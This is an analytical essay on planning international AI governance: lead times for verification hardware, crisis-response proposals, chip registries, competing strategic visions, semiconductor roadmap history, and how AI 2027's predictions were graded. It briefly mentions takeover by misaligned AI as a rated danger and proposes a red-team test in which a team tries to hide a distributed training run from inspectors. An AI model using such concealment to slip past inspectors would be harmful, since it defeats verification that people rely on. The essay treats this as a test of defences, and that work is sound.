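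The calculation depends on a complete list of steps. If factories and installers need another nine months after the trials, the latest start for the simpler equipment moves from July 2027 to October 2026, which has also passed. The latest start also leaves no room for mistakes, so if engineering projects planned for twelve months usually take fifteen, the planner should subtract fifteen.

Some tasks have time to spare, which planners call slack. Inspectors need nine months of training, but they can train during the trials, so their course can start as late as April 2028. Doubling the training budget now would not bring the agreement forward, but saving a month on the equipment would, because the equipment is on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

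What to do first depends on the deadline. If a planner accepts AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and wants the agreement by that December, work on even the simpler equipment had to start in June 2026, with no time allowed for installation. That planner has to look for methods that already exist.

### The Scramble

Planners can't work backward from the date of a crisis, because they don't know when it will come. "The Scramble", the 2026 proposal mentioned earlier, is a plan for this case. It predicts that the American government will start to take superintelligence seriously quite suddenly. In its scenario, the president summons the heads of the AI companies to the White House and asks whether they can slow down. Some reply that they have no good plan for slowing down, since their competitors might undercut them.

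AI companies face a real difficulty in slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

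The Scramble's author thinks the response will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than a treaty negotiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. In October 1962, President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the key decisions within thirteen days, with incomplete information and bitter disagreement inside the government. The author divides the response to an AI crisis into stages:

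| Stage | Length | What happens | How countries check on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Until the crisis | A small community prepares | No agreement to check yet |
| The scramble | 2 to 4 weeks | The president decides to act and seeks a first deal | Spies, satellites, inspectors and export data |
| Phase 1: interim deal | About 3 months | Strict requirements on the largest data centres, mostly by executive action | The same methods, used more intrusively |
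| Phase 2: durable deal | Open-ended | Other countries join, probably with a role for Congress | Technical systems developed during Phase 1 |
| Phase 3: safe superintelligence | Only if people want it and know how | Development continues | Not specified |

The interim deal would let AI development continue for now but stop companies before "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. American companies would sign a voluntary "Pacing Charter" listing what they would not do and how they would check on each other. The United States could start without China because it is ahead, but the author thinks it should not go far alone. The author guesses that China, now about six months behind, would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if American AI stopped advancing, because Chinese companies could no longer learn from new American models.

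The proposal's advice on priorities depends on resources growing greatly after the scramble. The equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff now think seriously about how to monitor and verify advanced AI. The author would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, to up to 10,000 or even 100,000 people. Funding would grow too. The American government spent about $4.6 trillion on COVID-19 relief, and a tiny fraction of that would far exceed all spending on AI verification so far.

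The author therefore thinks today's specialists should do only the work that must be ready before or during the scramble. They should leave cryptographic proofs of how a company trained its model, and elaborate enforcement hardware, to the much larger workforce that comes later. Officials wouldn't trust such systems on the first day anyway. For now, their tasks include counting chips through the supply chain, monitoring data centres by satellite and by the heat they give off, and writing inspection procedures. The author also wants someone to write the memo for the emergency meeting, and philanthropists to offer prizes for tools that are ready to use.

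The memo would have to answer hard questions. How large is the American lead, and what is the evidence for it? Could China be hiding a large data centre? If companies stop training but keep buying chips, will AI advance even faster when the deal ends? Who decides when development resumes, and how can that person avoid pressure from those who would profit from it?

The workforce estimate is informal, but its order of magnitude is plausible. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting in May on how outsiders can check claims about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers. Attendance can't give a precise count, since some attendees may not work on this full-time and some specialists will have missed the meeting, but it makes a figure in the thousands unlikely.

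### How well the Cuban comparison holds

Kennedy's photographers could see the missiles he wanted removed. The forum commenter mikko points out that it would be much harder to confirm that someone had stopped developing AI. If a Chinese laboratory reached recursive self-improvement and began to advance within hours or days, satellite pictures of its building might look the same before and after it agreed to stop.

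The interim deal can partly avoid this problem by restricting something visible. One reader of the proposal suggests forbidding the high-speed cabling that links racks of chips for large training runs. An inspector could see whether the cabling was there without learning anything about the model or the company's research. Engineers could still use the chips for smaller experiments on algorithms, so the restriction would become less effective over time, but it might last long enough for a three-month deal.

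The 1962 crisis also supports a different conclusion from the author's. If the government will trust only familiar tools in a crisis, someone has to make good tools familiar beforehand. The photographs came from the U-2, a spy plane that first flew in 1955. Kennedy could rely on it within hours because engineers had built it and analysts had learned to read its pictures years before.

Another reader agreed with the proposal but struggled to think of more than a couple of weeks of preparation. That estimate seems too low. Drafting the memo might take a few weeks, but a trial inspection needs a willing data centre, and a registry needs sellers to report what they sell. Another objection is that no president will call the meeting. In that case the memo is wasted, though it takes little effort, and the inspection procedures would still be useful for enforcing domestic rules.

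When nobody knows when a crisis will come, a planner can estimate the chance that a task will be finished before it, instead of calculating the latest start date. If such crises came at random, once every two years on average, a memo that takes three months would have an 88 per cent chance of being ready in time. Equipment that takes twelve months would have a 61 per cent chance, and equipment that takes twenty-four months would have a 37 per cent chance. Quick work is therefore the safer choice, as the author says. But a 37 per cent chance of having a much better tool may still be worth funding, especially if nobody could build it quickly once a crisis began.

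### Lead times that money cannot shorten

More staff can shorten work that they can divide among themselves. They can't shorten the time that a factory needs to make a new chip, or a test that has to run for months. A simple formula separates the two:

time needed after the crisis = fixed time + divisible work ÷ growth in staff

Here are three imaginary projects, each of which would take today's staff 24 months:

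| Project | Fixed time | Divisible work | Time with 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software | 1 month | 23 months | 1.2 months |
| Equipment from existing parts | 6 months | 18 months | 6.2 months |
| New chip, then trials | 15 months | 9 months | 15.1 months |

Only the software would be ready within the three months of the interim deal. A thousandfold increase in staff would save the other two projects less than a week more. A system's complexity therefore matters less than how much of its lead time is fixed. Work on a simple device that needs a new chip has to start right away, even if very complicated software can be left until later.

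Growing the staff would also take time. If each specialist could train five newcomers in three months, and each newcomer could then do the same, the workforce would grow sixfold every three months. It would take nearly eight months to grow a hundredfold, and the specialists would spend most of the interim deal teaching.

Building trust may take the longest, and hiring 10,000 more people in Washington wouldn't speed it up much. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It notes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. Chinese engineers would want to take apart any American device before it went into a Chinese data centre, and Americans would want to do the same with Chinese devices.

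Early work might also affect whether there is a deal at all. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and government policy can improve the prospects for later agreements by lowering the cost of verification and easing security concerns. The Scramble treats better verification mainly as something to develop in the time a first deal provides. If Harack is right, leaders who know that a workable verification method exists may be more willing to sign that first deal.

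The author has two good replies. The countries could renew the interim deal, and if China needs 10 to 14 months to catch up, the United States could wait six months for equipment without China catching up. AI systems might also speed up the engineering. Neither reply addresses the chip that takes 15 months, and a deal that relies on intrusive inspections and emergency powers may be hard to renew several times.

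The sensible compromise is to start the fixed part of slow projects now and leave most of the divisible part until later. Engineers can build one prototype, find out which components have long delivery times, and let hostile testers and foreign experts examine it. They don't need to perfect the software or equip a whole data centre yet. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, describes work on about this scale in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is piloting network taps and repeated computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo has a commercial interest in such work, but it agrees with the Scramble that new equipment should supplement spies, whistleblowers and audits.

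### What AI Futures Project would start with

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a December 2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project blog, gave a shorter list of priorities. Marsh looked for actions that the American government should take within two or three years, but was confident in only two proposals. Many others seemed good at first but had confusing effects once someone worked through them in a scenario.

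One is a joint select committee of Congress on human-level AI, perhaps limited to two years. It would bring together the best-informed members of both houses and give them their own specialist staff, access to classified information and the power to summon company leaders. The existing committees are large and overloaded, and few members know the subject. The committee does well on the second question, because later laws on inspections, reporting and emergency powers all need legislators who understand them. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and if its leaders wait a year to create the committee, half of that Congress's two-year term will have gone.

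The other is a two-part chip policy. The government would create a registry listing the location and owner of each AI chip. It would also pay for a kit that lets a data centre run finished models (inference) but not train new ones. Without such a kit, the only sure way to stop training in a data centre is to unplug it. AI companies would lobby hard against that because they would lose most of their income.

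The registry gets harder to build with every month of delay, because the number of chips grows and China makes more of its own. If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the starting value in METR's model, a registry of new sales that began in April 2027 would cover about 81 per cent of all compute by January 2029. One that began a year later would cover only 51 per cent. Marsh thinks officials could begin at once, using the Defense Production Act to collect information at home and intelligence agencies to look for chips abroad.

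Marsh and the Scramble agree on counting chips but differ on the kit. Marsh wants engineers to design it now and test it in small data centres. The government would also need an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. The Scramble would probably leave much of this until after the crisis. The formula above suggests dividing the work. Designing the kit and testing it in one small data centre take a lot of fixed time, so they should start now. Hiring thousands of installers can wait until a deal looks likely, but in the meantime someone should write their training course and find out how long security vetting takes.

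Marsh left five popular proposals off the list of priorities: better security for AI data centres, preparations to sabotage foreign ones, export controls on chips, export controls on the machines that make chips, and a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI. It is unclear whether export controls would make a deal more or less likely. If they strengthened the United States' position, China might be more willing to negotiate, but the United States might be less willing. Export controls should therefore be a higher priority if China is the reluctant party than if the United States is.

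AI Futures Project's *Plan A* suggestions for further work, posted in July 2026 the day after the scenario, form a much longer list. They are research topics without dates or an order, and many would matter only if governments had already slowed AI down. The five questions separate them fairly easily:

| Topic | When to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kit for inference-only data centres | Now | Parts of the work have long, fixed lead times |
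| Actions that would make secret AI projects harder | Now | Some may stop working once chips have disappeared |
| How much limits on research compute slow AI | Now | Every plan that limits compute depends on the answer |
| How Chinese leaders would view a deal | Now | China specialists already exist, and few work on this |
| A way to cap the number of robots | Later | Nobody needs it until a slowdown is under way |
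| How to spend $100 trillion on defence in the mid-2030s | Later | People will know far more about the threats |

How much a cut in research compute would slow AI progress affects what else governments might need to limit. AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make the rapid rise to superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the slowdown is near the low end of that range, governments might also need to limit algorithms, and compliance with those limits is much harder to check. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today, which AI companies could help to settle within months.

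The order of a plan can also change after publication. Kokotajlo's preference for regulating American companies first, for example, reverses the order in Plan A. Less than a month after Plan A came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out tentative proposals for such rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They had spent most of a week on the proposals, in response to the employees' letter, and hoped to have one they could firmly stand behind within a few months. A crisis of two to four weeks would be long enough to draft tentative proposals, but not to develop one to that standard. Regulating American companies first also moves some tasks forward, because American inspectors need legal access to American data centres before they need an agreement on access to Chinese ones.

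### A sample roadmap

The roadmap below is for a planner who wants an agreement by January 2029 and thinks a crisis could force one earlier. None of the suggested owners has committed to the work.

| Action | Owner | Date | Assumption | Observation that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the memo for an emergency White House meeting, with a draft charter for companies and a draft stop order | A legal research institute, with former national security officials and a China specialist | March 2027 | Officials will have weeks to act and will rely on existing powers | The White House adopts a detailed plan of its own |
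| Test an inference-only kit in one small data centre against a team of cheaters, and list the parts that take longest to obtain | DARPA, the American military's research agency | Contracts in March 2027, results in June | Some of the work takes longer than an interim deal would last | Suppliers and testers show that they can do all of it within three months |
| Record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip sold | The US Commerce Department | From April 2027 | Chips become harder to find as they spread | An audit shows that existing records already locate nearly all of them |
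| Create a joint select committee with specialist staff | The leaders of both houses of Congress | April 2027 | A durable deal will need new laws | An existing committee gets the same powers and staff |
| Hold a practice inspection, using only electricity records, satellite images and a check of the cabling | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and one data-centre operator | June 2027 | Dangerous training needs large data centres | A developer trains a leading model across many small sites |

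The memo comes first because it is cheap, takes the least time and could be needed in any month. Work on the kit starts at the same time because it requires the longest sequence of steps. If the test in June succeeds, engineers would have eighteen months to build a full-scale version, try it out and install it before January 2029.

A foundation could pay for the memo without anyone's permission. It can't create a registry or a committee, but it could pay for a draft of the registry rule and lend the committee a specialist. If it had money for only one more project, it should probably choose the practice inspection. Within days, the inspection would show whether electricity records and a look at the cables are enough to tell if a data centre is training a model. Both the memo and the kit depend on the answer.

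## How much agreement a community needs

The five actions in the sample roadmap belong to different organisations, which don't need to share a theory of change. The Commerce Department could record chip sales to enforce export controls, while a legal research institute could draft a stop order because its staff fear extinction. A community can aim for one shared roadmap, for several, or only for plans that don't undermine each other.

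Maas argues that consensus on one roadmap would end quarrels over which actions to support, but that several roadmaps may be better while nobody knows which theory is right, provided that the groups' actions stay coherent. Maas doesn't settle whether consensus would be a net gain.

The better choice depends partly on how many groups must be right for the work to succeed. Suppose five funders each rely on a theory of change with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

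| What success requires | Chance with one shared theory | Chance with five independent theories |
|---|---|---|
| At least one funder has the right theory | 60% | 99% |
| All five have the right theory | 60% | 8% |

Alignment research is closer to the top row, because one method that works could help everyone. A chip registry is closer to the bottom row, because it has gaps if some sellers define an advanced chip differently. A community can therefore want varied research but uniform technical standards.

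### Fifteen perspectives

*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* sorts the field's views into 15 clusters, each with its own assumptions, idea of success, historical analogies and recommended actions. "Skeptical" and "Prioritarian" are mainly reasons to wait or to work on something else, and "Perspective X" is a blank space for a view that Maas hasn't thought of. Three of the others show how far apart people in the field can be:

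- **Partisan:** pick a champion and help it develop transformative AI first, safely or in the service of good values.
- **Coalitional:** create a joint programme, to avoid a race and share the benefits.
- **Containing:** coordinate so that transformative AI arrives late or never.

One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and thought the field should do more or less all of them. Another replied that people have finite budgets and must decide how much to give each. Maas agreed that people can combine many of the perspectives, but pointed out that some conflict. For example, if the field ties itself to an American champion, Chinese officials will have less reason to trust its proposal for a joint programme.

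Maas tentatively prefers a portfolio of six perspectives that mostly produce information or keep options open, such as doing research, building a network of experts and making institutions flexible. If timelines were extremely short and the chances of alignment reasonably good, Maas would switch to laws written for future AI and to technical work on aligning the first human-level system. If alignment had very little chance of success, Maas would switch to Containing. So even someone who favours a portfolio expects to narrow it as evidence arrives, and two people with the same portfolio today may then disagree.

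### Nine visions of success

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares nine visions of how the world could safely get through the arrival of powerful AI. It rates each vision on feasibility and on three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. *Visions of Victory*, BlueDot Impact's course page about the study, places the visions on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development.

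The ratings are subjective, but keeping them separate is useful because a planner who fears war more than misaligned AI can give the war rating more weight.

Two cruxes that divide the visions are how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries. Who is ahead matters enormously if a one-year lead in AI would bring military dominance, but visions built around winning lose much of their appeal if that lead would bring only somewhat faster economic growth.

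Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all the visions. Increasing the US lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

The support for security has limits, as Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, shows. The essay examines "mutual assured AI malfunction", a standoff like the one in MIRI's Threat of Sabotage scenario. Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with a rough probability for each:

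1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that such a standoff slows AI. Someone who wants this to happen should oppose the highest level of data-centre security, partly so that cyberattacks remain an alternative to missiles, while someone who would rather the United States raced should want data centres hardened in advance. Delaney finds three actions that suit both: research on verification, research on alignment, and making the American government more aware of the risks.

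### Different futures and different people

An action can work across possible futures and still lack support from people with different visions. The Centre for Future Generations chose its policy options for Europe to work whichever AI future unfolds, whereas IAPS looks for objectives that people with different visions can support. The table gives an example of each combination of these two properties.

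| | Most visions support it | Visions disagree about it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to its supporters whether AI progress is fast or slow | Protecting AI models from criminals | Increasing the US lead over China |
| Useful only if progress is slow | A six-year degree for AI inspectors | A government AI laboratory that takes ten years to build |

Evidence about the pace of AI can move an action from one row to another, because everyone will eventually see how fast AI advances. That evidence may not bring people's visions closer together. Delaney and colleagues describe their cruxes as empirical, but Delaney also lists disagreements that are partly about values, such as how good a future shared with China would be.

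Suppose two officials agree that alignment has a 60 per cent chance of success if a standoff slows AI down and a 30 per cent chance in a race. They also agree that the standoff has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear war, which they both value at zero. Both give 100 points to a good future led by the United States, so the race is worth 30 points. One gives 80 points to a good future shared with China, which makes the standoff worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 80, or about 38 points. The other gives that shared future 50 points, which makes the standoff worth 24. The two officials therefore want opposite policies on data-centre security, even though they agree on every forecast.

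A funder would do better to ask each official how much a shared future would have to be worth before they changed sides, because another forecast will not resolve this dispute. Here the threshold is 62.5 points. If neither official will change sides, the funder can spend the money on something both support, such as verification.

### A proposed common standard

*Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* proposes something closer to a common plan, modelled on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The plan's developers listed the measures recommended in about 50 overviews by AI companies, governments, academics and civil society. They grouped the measures by purpose over three rounds, and six experts reviewed the result.

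The three goals are to develop the means of making transformative AI safe, to ensure that deployed systems are safe, and to make society resilient to disruption. Under these are nine subgoals:

- develop the technical means to create safe AI;
- establish best practices for creating it;
- give regulators visibility into AI development;
- increase government control of AI;
- secure AI from bad actors;
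- give leading developers incentives to build safe AI;
- build resilience to disruption;
- build resilience to catastrophe;
- take cross-cutting measures that support several of the others.

A ministry could use this list to find gaps, such as having nine programmes on safety testing but none on keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. Governments could also describe their laws in the same terms, making it easier to see where the laws are compatible.

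The list is less useful for deciding what to do first. Unlike the Sustainable Development Goals, the first version of the standard has no dated targets or indicators. The proposal raises a good question about how success or failure in developing reliable tests of AI models should affect what governments do next. Answering it requires a detailed map of how the measures depend on each other, which the developers list as a next step. One entry might be that regulators should base licences on tests if they can reliably detect a dangerous ability by June 2027, and limit compute otherwise.

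The developers try to include only measures that most experts would accept in principle. But people can accept a heading and disagree about what belongs under it. A reader pointed out that "epistemic security" could mean helping people recognise AI-written messages, or it could mean censorship and government propaganda bots. The developers replied that they were inclined to leave out the controversial measures. Leaving them out keeps the list acceptable, but a government facing a flood of AI propaganda would still have to decide whether to use them.

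International bodies already agree on broad priorities for AI governance. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected to find rival blocs but found the bodies were arriving at equivalent priorities. The G20 was one of the nine, yet the American government still planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

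A more modest aim is a shared vocabulary. Marsh complains that strategists jump between a "Manhattan Project", an "Apollo Project" and a "CERN for AI" without discussing how countries would set up or leave such an institution. Two people who both support a "CERN for AI" may later discover that one wants China in it and the other doesn't. Agreeing on definitions would expose that difference early without requiring anyone to change their strategy.

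### The semiconductor roadmaps

The chip industry coordinated around a technical projection for more than two decades. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) recounts how Gordon Moore plotted the trend that became Moore's law in 1965. In its usual form, the law predicts that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. Moore later co-founded Intel, which couldn't keep up with the trend alone because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment.

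The American industry association started a national roadmap in 1992. Organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*. The roadmap looked up to 15 years ahead, and its committee fully revised it in odd-numbered years until 2013.

The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on the national version. They projected what future chips would be like and drew up a roadmap for each major technology needed to make them. At the time, factories made chips with features 0.5 micrometres wide, and the factories under construction would reach 0.35 and 0.25. Each step halves the area of a component, so about twice as many fit on a chip.

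The shared dates reduced a risk that no company could remove alone. A lens that can print features 0.25 micrometres wide has little use until someone sells a light-sensitive coating that can record them. With a common roadmap, the lens maker and the chemical company could aim for the same size in the same year.

Progress sped up in the late 1990s, most of all in memory chips and microprocessors, according to the National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009). The roadmaps may have contributed, but chip companies were also competing hard, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the roadmaps helped. Semiconductor Digest reports that the committee later reorganised the roadmap around uses such as smartphones and small servers because the old method could no longer capture how the industry was changing.

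AI governance as a whole can't copy this. Nearly all chipmakers wanted to improve on the same measure by making more transistors at a lower cost. Time horizons measure what AI can do, but some people want them to grow more slowly. There is no comparable measure of how well the world is governing AI. Interests are also more opposed. The lens maker gained when the chemical company succeeded, while an American lead in AI is a loss for China.

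People also disagree about what AI governance is for. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes deeply divided groups, some worried about far-future risks and others about the harm that chatbots and deepfakes do now. Fewer deepfake frauds would be progress to people worried about present harm but nearly irrelevant to those worried about the far future.

AI also changes too quickly for a two-year revision cycle. Moore's law predicts one doubling in two years, while AI time horizons, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, would double nearly seven times, a hundredfold increase.

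Verification is the part of the field most like the chip industry. Network taps, tamper-proof cases, inspection procedures and trained installers are little use without each other, and the people working on them want the same result. They could agree on a specification for January 2029, such as a system that detects a forbidden training run within 30 days, adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of a data centre and reveals nothing about the operator's designs. Each team could then work out what its part has to achieve and by when.

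### Forecasts that change what happens

The chip roadmaps helped make their own forecasts come true, because suppliers invested to meet the dates. This did little harm, since the industry wanted the result. A widely shared forecast about AI could likewise help bring about a result that nobody wants.

Suppose the United States and China would each race to superintelligence if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to race. Each puts the chance at 40 per cent, so neither races. A respected group then publishes a forecast of 60 per cent. If both governments believe it, both race. The forecast looks accurate, even though there would have been no race without it.

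Investment can have a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* cites research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that such visions lock countries in, because governments want returns on their investments and have to fulfil their promises.

Expecting an event can also prevent it. Delaney notes that if American leaders expected China to sabotage their projects, and expected to back down, they might decide not to race visibly. An observer would then see no sabotage and might wrongly conclude the threat had never mattered.

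Forecasters can reduce the problem by making forecasts conditional. Sarma and colleagues want them to estimate how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. For example, a government told only that there is a 60 per cent chance of a race may start racing, but it has a reason to talk if it also learns that talks would lower the chance to 25 per cent.

### Shared blind spots

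When a whole community relies on one model of AI and politics, a mistake in that model affects every plan at once. *The New AI Policy Frontier* describes the early platform of the AI safety movement, which assumed that a few powerful developers would build a small number of centrally governed systems. Licences for developers, controls on who can use a system and rules about its behaviour all become harder to enforce if hundreds of companies can build comparable systems. A funder who had supported all three might have thought the money was well spread, even though an error in that one assumption could weaken them all.

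Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. They suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and having independent institutions test the most influential models. They value structured disagreement more than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their RAND review, with people directing, checking and revising it. If many forecasters use the same models this way, they may make the same errors without consulting each other.

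In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the dominant stories about AI treat the future as largely fixed and so narrow the range of policies that seem viable. They compare three groups: people who warn of extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI developed as fast as possible, and critical scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. Those who fear extinction favour centralised control led by experts, which sidelines democratic debate. Accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile.

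The evidence for this is limited. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text from each group. This can show what each text leaves out, but not which options a minister stopped considering. They also cite a study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, in which different groups described the problem in conflicting ways, so lawmakers there at least had access to more than one account of it.

Some people who fear extinction still examine alternatives to the policy they prefer. Barnett and Scher favour a halt but also ask how a US National Project could be made safer, for example by aiming at one strategic capability instead of superintelligence. Their work is mostly about how governments can control AI, though. Someone who starts from present harms might ask who can challenge an inspector's decision, or what happens to the private messages that monitoring equipment copies. Critics raised the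 privacy problem in Plan A after its publication. A civil-liberties lawyer on the drafting team could have raised it earlier without agreeing that extinction is likely.

### Checking plans for conflicts

Groups with different visions can look for conflicts by reviewing each other's planned actions. The table does this for four actions and three visions. Its entries are judgements, some based on Delaney's essay.

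| Action | For a planner who wants the US to win a race | For a planner who wants a standoff | For a planner who wants a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Useful if the race becomes too dangerous | Needed to keep the standoff stable | Needed to enforce the halt |
| A registry of AI chips | Helps export controls, but a leaked copy would give attackers a list of targets | Makes secret projects harder | Needed to find the chips |
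| The highest level of data-centre security | Wanted | Unwanted | Prevents theft, but could hide a breach |
| Training AI across many small sites | Wanted, as protection against attack | Unwanted, because sabotage becomes harder | Unwanted, because inspectors could miss sites |

The conflict over the registry is easy to reduce, because the Commerce Department can keep the locations classified. Training across many sites is a bigger problem. Most of the proposed verification methods assume that dangerous training needs large data centres, so training across many sites would undermine verification research, which all three planners have some reason to support.

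The engineers working on distributed training and those working on verification need to know what the other group is building, but they don't have to agree about who should lead in AI. CAISI could add several small, linked sites to the practice inspection planned for June 2027 and ask a team that specialises in distributed training to hide a training run there.

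## Checking the models against events

If CAISI runs the practice inspection, it will find out whether inspectors can spot a training run spread across several sites. Planners can't test most of a roadmap's assumptions this way, so they have to write down what they expect and compare it with what happens.

A plan to open the chip registry in April 2027 rests on three kinds of prediction: that AI will advance at a certain speed, that the Commerce Department will start on time, and that the records will make secret AI projects easier to find. Benchmark scores are evidence about the speed, and anyone can see whether the department starts on time, but the registry's effect on secret projects is much harder to check. If the registry opens on schedule and no secret project turns up, it may have deterred one or missed one, or nobody may have attempted one.

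### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a good test case because it gives numbers and dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over coding and then research during 2027.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 in reality.

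The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. The forecast was that the best score would rise from 72 per cent at the time to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual rise, to 74.5 per cent, was less than a fifth of that. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, and then across them. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which mostly grew on schedule, and the authors didn't want it to dominate. The result also depends on the baseline. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the authors' model, but at only 0.66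 times the pace shown in a graph they had shared, which contained an error.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the average obscured the most important number. The authors estimated that uplift, the speed-up AI gives to AI companies' research, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The scenario's feedback loop depends on this speed-up, whereas data centres can be built on schedule without research getting faster. The authors had also lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, so part of the gap came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025. One reply to the newsletter was that revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

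An independent tracker instead divides the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each a status. AI agents gather the evidence, and a person approves every change. After about a year, it listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead and 10 as on track, or 51 per cent in total. Only 4 were behind, and the other 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. Excluding those 22, the share that was confirmed, ahead or on track rises to 87 per cent. Neither percentage measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, since a prediction that came true six months late can still count as confirmed.

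FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with the news but did not score it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been the most cautious contributor to the scenario's timeline forecast. It acknowledged that a story is hard to grade, because nobody can count how many details were right or measure how close they came.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, shows the difficulty of matching events to a scenario. The model found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch matched this to a passage set in late 2025, in which training in coding also makes an AI system a good hacker. The tracker matched it to a more capable system that appears in early 2027. The event therefore came a few months late by the first reading and about a year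 early by the second.

| Assessment | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | Pace of numerical predictions | About 65% |
| Independent tracker, spring 2026 | Status of 53 predictions | 51% confirmed, ahead or on track |
| FutureSearch, April 2026 | Resemblance between story and events | No score |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Pace, with a revised list of predictions | About 70–90% |

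Progress may have sped up between February and August, but the list of predictions also changed. The August list left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. It also left out the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well, so it isn't clear whether the changes raised or lowered the result. Finding out whether reality was catching up with the scenario would require grading the same predictions by the same method on both dates.

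Early checks also tend to cover the easiest predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, put progress only about a month behind the scenario and found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Yet SWE-bench scores had still not reached 85 per cent by the end of the year.

### Predictions about governments and companies

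The scenario was less accurate about how some actors would respond. In its section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party brings the country's AI projects together and makes acquiring compute a high priority. AI Futures Project concluded in August that this had not happened. The scenario also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real lead was at most two months. OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security assumed in the scenario.

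These errors matter as much to a planner as a wrong benchmark score. An American company with a nine-month lead could pause for half a year and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead it would need its rivals' agreement.

The scenario is harder to check against events between Anthropic and the American government. In it, the Defense Department hires the leading AI company, and people sympathetic to AI safety are later pushed aside. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two then fell out over the company's limits on how the military could use its models, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked the designation.

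FutureSearch saw a close parallel, because the government had treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty. But the scenario's leading company gets on well with the government at first, as OpenAI did when it accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. The prediction was right if worded as "the government will get more involved with AI companies", but wrong if worded as "the government will sideline individual employees". A planner can avoid this argument by predicting a specific act by a set date, such as "by 30 June 2027, the Commerce Department will have proposed a rule on recording chip sales".

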